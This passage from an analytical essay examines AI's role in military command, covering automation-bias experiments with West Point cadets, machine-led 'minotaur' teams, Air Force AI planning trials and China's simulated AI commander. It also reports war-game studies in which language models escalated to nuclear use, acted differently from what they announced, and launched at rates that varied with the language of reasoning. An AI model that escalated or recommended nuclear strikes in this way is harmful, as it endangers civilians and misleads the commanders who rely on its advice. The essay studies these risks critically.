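Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. This is plausible, but those rates include people who correctly changed a wrong answer. People with moderate knowledge may have changed their answers often because the advice was useful, so the curve alone doesn't prove that they trusted the AI too much.

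Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were under 26 and had attended university. They measured mistakes in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
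| Easier rounds with advice from an AI | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the public to follow the AI into a mistake. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain this, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. The public scored 52% when practising, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores, but other differences between the groups could still explain it. For example, the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

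The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Each person had five easier rounds and got AI advice in four of every nine rounds on average. For 702 people, that would be about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice, close to the 1,592 in the table. So the table's count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who got the answer right, heard that the AI agreed and changed nothing would then count as rejecting correct advice. If so, 45% greatly overstates how often people distrusted good advice.

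The cadets' response to information about testing may be the result most useful to armies. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they were told the adviser, whether human or AI, had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they were told testing was still under way. The comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between the two cases. A commander should want officers to trust a system more if it has passed its tests, provided the tests resemble the war in which it will be used.

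Even so, the cadets were not under fire, and each did the task only ten times. The experiment can't show how they would treat recommendations in combat after seeing hundreds of them in one night.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

In these experiments, the machine was an adviser. Some people who study military AI expect it to become something closer to a boss.

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original American directive on autonomous weapons, popularised the idea of *centaur* teams, named after the mythical creature with a human head and torso on a horse's body. In these teams, people direct the machines, which contribute speed and strength.

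Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect that in important kinds of fighting, machines will direct people more often than people direct machines. They call these machine-led teams minotaurs, after the monster with a bull's head on a human body. Their main reason is that software has improved faster at planning than robots have at physical work. A computer can choose targets, but it is much harder to build a robot that can load a gun in the mud, clear a building or repair a ship's engine. An army that divides work by ability may therefore assign planning to machines and physical work to soldiers.

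Software already directs some civilian work. In Amazon's warehouses, it tells workers what to collect and where to find it. Algorithms also choose many truck drivers' routes and monitor how they drive. The Hoover Institution describes a possible military version, in which one AI system assigns a target to a missile battery and another tells the crew where to move and when to fire.

People can lose the decision without anyone formally putting a machine in charge. Suppose a soldier's headset marks a figure as a threat, using information from drones and satellites that the soldier can't see. The soldier may be wrong to ignore the warning, and ignoring it could endanger others. Sparrow and Henschke expect such advice to gradually gain the force of an order. They also suspect that some systems whose operators officially approve each shot are already minotaurs, because the operators rarely disagree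 with the machine.

They find the idea of a machine commanding soldiers troubling, but think the moral case for it is strong if it helps armies win and protects soldiers. One objection is that a machine can't respect the people it sends to die. They reply that human officers also use soldiers as a means to an end, and that soldiers accept this when they enlist. They still feel that something would be wrong with giving a machine that authority.

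Scharre replied to the article in the U.S. Army War College's *AI* (2023), a podcast debate with Sparrow. He found the article compelling as a warning but stressed that governments choose how to use technology. He thought armed forces were moving slowly and put AI's share of the American defence budget at about 1%. He expected officers to resist losing tasks that define their profession, as sailors once resisted the change from sail to steam. Commanders might also distrust a machine whose best moves they couldn't understand.

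The point about slow adoption is out of date, since the Pentagon now wants an "AI-first" force. Scharre also described a development in chess that supports the other side of the argument. For a time, teams of people and computers played better than either did alone, but the computers became so good that the human partner only got in the way. War has no fixed rules and commanders can't see the whole situation, so the same may not happen there, or may take much longer.

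Sparrow and Henschke's argument also has a weakness. Soldiers can control machines remotely, as Ukraine's did in the attack near Lyptsi, so robots can take over some of the physical work without being good at moving by themselves.

Both sides accept that the answer depends partly on how much of the army one looks at. A squad that follows an AI's instructions is a minotaur, even if a human colonel set the AI's mission. The colonel still commands, but the squad's lieutenant may keep the title while deciding very little. The captain in Vietnam was in a similar position when senior officers directed him from helicopters, although he could argue with them.

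Paul Lushenko and Sparrow studied what future officers think about such technology, in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). Kahn and colleagues summarise this and a related study as showing that some military groups trust AI in theory but have conservative views on how armies should use and supervise it, although researchers often assume that young soldiers will readily trust it. That gives some support to Scharre's prediction of resistance, but what people say they would accept is weak evidence of how they will act when a headset warns them of a threat.

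### Does competition in speed force people out?

Sparrow and Henschke also rely on Thomas Adams's 2001 argument that faster weapons leave people less time to think, so an army that waits for human decisions will lose to one that doesn't. Armies would then have to hand decisions over to machines, even if they preferred not to. The argument draws on the American air force colonel John Boyd, who described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting oneself, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster can act before its opponent has adjusted.

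Whether this forces people out depends on how much of the cycle the human decision takes. Suppose an artillery unit needs ten minutes to find and identify a target, two to get approval, and eight to aim, fire and hit it. Removing the approval would shorten the cycle from 20 minutes to 18, which will seldom decide a battle. But suppose a ship detects a missile 30 seconds before impact and needs 15 seconds to shoot it down. If a person needs 20 seconds to decide, the missile will hit before the ship can shoot it down.

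Competition in speed can therefore force people out of decisions in close-in defence, but seldom out of decisions to attack stationary targets. Air battles may be more like the ship's situation, especially if both sides use autonomous aircraft.

A fast decision is useful only if it is a good one, and several historical examples also count against the claim that the faster side wins. Hill and Niemi mention the Roman general Fabius, who avoided decisive battles with Hannibal, and America's enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan, who drew out their wars. They argue that a force can also gain an advantage by slowing its opponent's decisions or making them irrelevant.

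Better technology doesn't always produce faster decisions. The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command* reports that the United States took 24 hours to prepare an air tasking order, the plan that assigns aircraft to missions, during the Vietnam War. Preparing one took 72 to 96 hours in the 1991 Gulf War and over Kosovo in 1999. Those air campaigns went far better for the Americans than the one in Vietnam, so planning speed can't have been the main reason for success.

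In the Iran war, the Americans apparently became much faster while keeping the commander's approval, because most of the time they saved had previously been spent handling information. But when everything else speeds up, the human decision takes a larger share of the total time. If finding, aiming at and hitting the target in the artillery example took two minutes instead of 18, a two-minute approval would be half the cycle. The pressure to shorten the approval would grow, and officers could approve faster without anyone changing the rules.

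Hill and Niemi expect automation to change which people decide. They doubt that a junior officer could usefully intervene in a group of robots that coordinate at machine speed, so they think human control will move to higher headquarters. Simonetti and Tripodi also expect machines to speed up observation, orientation and action, but they believe the decision itself will still need human judgement.

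Fear of being slower than a rival may matter as much as actually being slower, because each government may hand decisions to machines if it thinks the other has. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) lists the speed of AI-enabled warfare among the risks that researchers have identified, along with the loss of human "firebreaks", the points at which a person can stop a crisis from getting worse. Sparrow would rule out starting a war on a machine's advice. Governments usually have more time for that decision than a ship's crew has, so the need for speed is a poor reason to automate it.

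### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The evidence that training helps is encouraging but limited. The West Point cadets made fewer mistakes than the public, but they weren't randomly assigned to military training, so something else may explain the difference. If Horowitz and Kahn are right about the effect of a little knowledge, a short introduction to AI could even make soldiers trust it too much.

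A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs encourage users to think critically about the software's recommendation and verify it independently. Adding an explanation isn't enough, because one that is too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A targeting screen could have the reviewer classify an image before it shows the software's answer. That takes time, so an army would have to give each reviewer fewer targets.

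The accident investigations support more practical changes, such as showing altitude clearly, training crews on false alarms and giving them someone to consult. Annett and Giordano propose compulsory human checkpoints, outputs that people can understand and records that auditors can inspect. Their suggestions are sensible, but they give no test results. A checkpoint also achieves little if the person has only 96 seconds to decide and has seen only correct recommendations all week.

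Armies could measure whether their reviewers still make decisions. Airport security services already insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. An army could similarly insert wrong recommendations among the real ones, as long as nobody could act on them. If reviewers caught only six of 20, the commander would know that the check was failing before a wrong recommendation killed anyone. Counting how often people reject real recommendations is less informative, because a low number could mean either good software or inattentive reviewers.

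None of this helps if officers can no longer do the work themselves. Sparrow warned in the podcast that generals may lose their skills if machines take over their decisions in real wars. An officer who has never chosen targets without software can still reject its advice, but may have no good basis for doing so.

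## Could a machine do the commander's own work?

An officer who can no longer choose targets without software depends on the software to choose well. Higher up, commanders and their staffs are becoming dependent on software in the same way to plan operations and decide their purpose. If machines come to do this work well, the case for human command can't rest on results alone.

### Prediction and judgement

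Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that AI makes people more important in war. Avi Goldfarb is an economist, and Jon Lindsay is the political scientist who studied how military information systems lose their advantage. A summary from Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, sets out the four parts of a decision in their account:

- data about the situation;
- prediction, which interprets the data;
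- judgement, which works out what best serves one's goals and values;
- action.

Machine learning has made prediction easier, so people use it more. This makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, because people need both to use predictions well. Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that armies at war may have neither.

Suppose software predicts that one plan has a 90% chance of taking a bridge, with 200 casualties, and that a second has a 60% chance, with 50 casualties. The first plan raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points but adds 150 casualties, so it is better only if taking the bridge is worth more than 500 casualties (150 ÷ 0.3). Better software could make the predictions more accurate, but someone still has to decide how many casualties the bridge is worth.

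Faster targeting also increases an army's need for someone who knows what its strikes are meant to achieve. AI helped American forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran, according to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) called human judgement a strategic liability as well as a strength. An enemy could exploit a force's dependence on it, for example by dividing the people who set the force's aims.

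The argument fits the AI of 2022 better than the AI of late 2026. Models can now work on a plan for hours without help, generate questions about its purpose, and give reasons for a choice between conflicting aims. A commander could ask one what the bridge is worth and get a reasoned answer. A model could also use the commander's past choices to predict the answer this commander would give, so that part of judgement becomes a prediction task.

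That works best for choices that come up often. A general may approve hundreds of strikes but decide only once whether to recommend a ceasefire. The model's figure for the bridge is also only a proposal. Two governments with different aims could reasonably value the same bridge differently, and more data wouldn't show which was right. So Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is now stronger as a claim about who should set the aims than about what machines can't do.

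"More important" is also ambiguous. If one planner with AI can do the work of 20, that planner matters more than before, but the army needs 19 fewer planners.

### The air force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI on part of a staff's work in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that software teams had two weeks to build their tools for the second experiment. The table also includes MASH, a larger successor that combined several tools.

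| Experiment | Task | People without AI | AI tools | Quality of the AI's plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, summer 2025 | Battle planning | Not reported | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH-2, 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | About as accurate as people's |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Plan responses to unfamiliar problems | About 19 minutes, 48% workable | Under a minute | 97% workable for the best tool |
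| MASH, May 2026 | Identify problems, match forces to them and produce plans | One task in 50–60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time | Not reported |

A general on the project told Breaking Defense that some of the AI's plans in DASH-2 would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing a sensor that didn't suit the weather. Writing for the air force, Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true, since people make mistakes too.

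A commander given many machine-generated plans would need some way to find the invalid ones. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Henley also mentions an algorithm whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and one adjustment would have raised that to over 90%. At 70%, 90 of every 300 solutions would be invalid.

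DASH-3 produced the most striking result. According to the official figures in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the best tool's plans were workable, compared with 48% of people's. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) explains that a plan counted as workable if, essentially, it could succeed within limits such as fuel and the available forces.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) describes several ways the comparison favoured the machine. The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, and its makers had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated all the written material beforehand. The human planners had to remember about 20 pages of new documents and work without their usual classified networks, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. Most had trained for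 air operations but had to solve problems that also involved ships, space or electronic warfare. One had only two years' training.

So the 48% is weak evidence of how an experienced staff would do on a familiar problem. But officers also face unfamiliar problems in war, and software that retains every page has a real advantage there. The result therefore still matters, even though the conditions were hard for people.

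The work the experiment left out matters more for the question of command. Producing options is one of 13 steps in the air force's model for making an executable plan. The briefing included the commander's intent, so people had already supplied the aims. DASH-3 mostly tested prediction, in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, and the best machine did it very well.

Later experiments were more realistic, but no scores for the quality of their plans have been published. MASH combined tools from different companies, and *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (DefenseScoop) reports that early results again showed much faster decisions. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, September 2026) describes another DASH, in which a Space Force officer led a crew of air force battle managers. None of these accounts describes the fairest test, in which experienced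 officers would grade plans without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them.

### A smaller staff

Armed forces are already adopting such tools. The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. According to Richards and Arrington, it continuously scans intelligence and turns its findings into options within seconds, while people still select the targets. *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) reports that NATO declared its own version of Maven fully operational in August.

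Richards and Arrington want AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, and to leave largely intact the part that coordinates the information and takes responsibility for it. A smaller headquarters is easier to move and hide, but a staff with no spare people may not cope when a network fails or it loses a section chief. They propose that the Pentagon try the idea in one headquarters first.

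Officers learn by doing the work that AI would take over. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders develop what Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a whole situation quickly, through practice, and that reliance on AI erodes it. They also warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same models and nobody notices what those models miss. A human staff partly avoids this because its members have different experience. An army could preserve some of that variety by using several models, or by having officers plan without AI in some exercises.

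### Language models in nuclear war games

Planning tools work towards aims that people set. War games that put a language model in a leader's place come closer to testing judgement, because the model has to decide how much risk an aim justifies.

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries. Most models escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models could be more aggressive. The models tested are now several generations old.

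In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models lead two fictional nuclear powers against each other. They played 21 games, 12 of them with a deadline. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the actions up to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of them.

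The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125) | Tactical nuclear use (450) | Threat of strategic attack (850) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every time against the other models and rarely reached the level of nuclear use, so a tester who had seen only those games would have thought it cautious. But when there was a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won 75% of them.

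The game's rules explain part of these alarming results. Whichever side took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game, so conceding usually meant losing territory. To represent accidents, the game also sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

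The figures for tactical use may also be too high. The threshold for use is 450, and a threat of strategic attack scores 850, so a model that only made such a threat would apparently be counted as having used tactical weapons. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that the deadlines came with different scenarios, which makes their effect hard to isolate.

Later studies asked models for a single decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a fictional country on the last move of a game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, and using them guaranteed victory without retaliation. The instructions stressed winning and did not mention civilians or ethics.

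When the country was already winning and had no need to attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then told the model which language to reason in, keeping the rest of the prompt in English. It launched in 93% of runs when told to use English and in 37% when told to use Japanese. Five of the other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

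The facts and the stated aim were the same in every language, so the difference lay in how much weight the model gave to the harm. That weighting is judgement in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. People's judgement also varies with how a question is worded, but a commander would hardly expect a planner to value a city differently because the question had been translated.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. It varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, models chose among no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat and a nuclear attack.

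Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers in these scenarios included a nuclear threat or attack, though every model recommended an actual attack less than 2% of the time. All five answers to a question matched in only 43% of cases. In 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others, so a general who asked again might have received very different advice.

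The models' answers also varied by country, with nuclear options chosen in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. That may reflect real differences in policy rather than bias. Jensen and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so the study can't show whether human advisers would be steadier. The five fixed options also left out things a real adviser might suggest, such as private talks.

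GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, which shows how much the results depend on the test.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country against another AI | Reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country against another AI | Reached it in 100% of games |
| Touchent, in English | Advise on a move where launching always wins | Launched in 100% of runs |
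| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five responses to a written crisis | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The percentages count different things, so they don't measure the same tendency. But someone who read only one of these studies could have called the model safe or reckless, depending on which one. Newer models have since replaced it and may be steadier, but a high planning score wouldn't prove that. An army would need to test the exact system it meant to use, many times and in many kinds of crisis.

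### China's "AI commander"

China's military has reportedly put a machine in supreme command, though only in simulation. In 2024 the South China Morning Post described a "virtual commander" at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College. It imitates a human commander's experience, ways of thinking and personality, including the flaws. It holds the highest command authority in large computer war games involving every branch of the armed forces. The researchers, led by the engineer Jia Chenxing, confined it to the laboratory.

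A machine commander that copies human flaws is useful for practice, because real opponents have flaws too. The project doesn't show that China intends to let a machine command in war, and its official military newspaper, the People's Liberation Army Daily, has consistently rejected the idea. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles. The number that explicitly left the final decision to a human commander when forces use AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of that rise reflects growing coverage of AI. As a share of all articles that mentioned AI, these articles rose from about 4.7% to 6.1%.

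The newspaper's main reason is that only a person can bear the risks and responsibility of war. The conclusion in Australian doctrine is much the same. Lim cautions that the newspaper shows what the institution is willing to endorse, not what officers privately think.

China's leaders may look to AI to make up for weak and inexperienced officers, which differs from the aim the newspaper describes. Lim discusses this suggestion, which Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul base on procurement records. By January 2026, five of the six members whom Xi Jinping had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were gone.

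Lim thinks the purges could undermine that plan. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate how ready their units are, and planning software that relies on their reports will reproduce their exaggerations. Software that uses radar or camera data is much less vulnerable to this problem. The newspaper discusses both bad data and false reporting, but Lim found no article that connected the purges to the data AI would use. If Lim is right, China could have excellent prediction but neither of the things that Goldfarb and Lindsay think it needs.

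### Who decides to use nuclear weapons?

Governments have been most willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons, where the stakes are highest. According to Jensen and colleagues, all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use these weapons.

These promises differ in how much they cover. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping people involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision itself. Under the narrower 2024 wording, software could choose which options a president sees, as long as the president picked one. The wider 2022 wording might forbid this, depending on which actions count as critical.

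A leader with only minutes to respond to a reported attack would rely heavily on the prepared options. If a language model had helped to draft them, its tendency to suggest nuclear threats could affect the outcome even if everyone kept the narrower promise. Other countries would find it hard to check either promise, because they can't inspect the software behind a president's briefing.

The pledges are about who has the right to make the decision, so they don't depend on people making it better than machines would.

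### Being able to command and being entitled to

Colonel John Ohlund directs the air force team behind the planning experiments. He told DefenseScoop that an air battle manager has no authority to order an operation in space or cyberspace but can prepare the options for a general. He wants computers to do that preparation.

Armies have long accepted that the best planner may not be in command. A captain may plan better than the general and still have no right to give orders to the division, because authority comes from law and appointment. Experiments such as war games can measure a machine's ability, but winning every one would not give it authority. A government could grant that authority by changing the law, even if the machine performed badly.

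Ability still matters in choosing a commander. Governments dismiss incompetent generals because soldiers' lives depend on good decisions. If a machine planned much better than any general, more soldiers would die if the government refused to use its plans, and their families would have good reason to object. But a government can usually use the machine's plans without putting it in command, so that a human commander still answers for the result.

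### Does a commander who always follows the planner still command?

Suppose a machine picks the better of two plans 95% of the time and the general does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree in 23% of cases, with the machine right in 19% of all cases and the general right in 4%. When they disagree, the machine is therefore right about 83% of the time. A general who has no information that the machine lacks should follow it every time.

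The best argument that such a general still commands is that following good advice is a decision. The general set the aim, chose this planner because of its record, can stop using it and will be held responsible for what happens. We don't usually say that patients who always take a good doctor's advice have lost control of their lives.

The best argument against relying on the general's power to refuse is that it does nothing if the general can't tell when to use it. Plans also contain choices about aims. A machine planner might always spare its own side's troops at the expense of civilians, and a general who looked only at the chance of success would adopt that preference without noticing. It is hard to say what a general contributed if any other officer in the post would have approved exactly the same orders.

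Whether a general who relies on a machine's plans is still in command depends on the general, and an army could test this. It could change the general's stated aim and see whether the plan changed with it. It could also secretly include workable plans that serve the wrong purpose and see whether the general rejected them. A general who passed both tests could follow the machine on nearly everything else and still be in command.

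The Prussian army had a partnership of this kind during the Napoleonic Wars. Field Marshal Gebhard von Blücher left most of the planning to his chief of staff, August von Gneisenau, and openly admitted how much he owed him. After Napoleon beat them at Ligny in June 1815, Gneisenau had doubts about going to the aid of their ally, the Duke of Wellington, whom he distrusted. Blücher had promised to help, decided that keeping the promise was worth the risk, and insisted on going. The staff worked out the march, and two days after Ligny the Prussians reached Waterloo in time to help defeat Napoleon.
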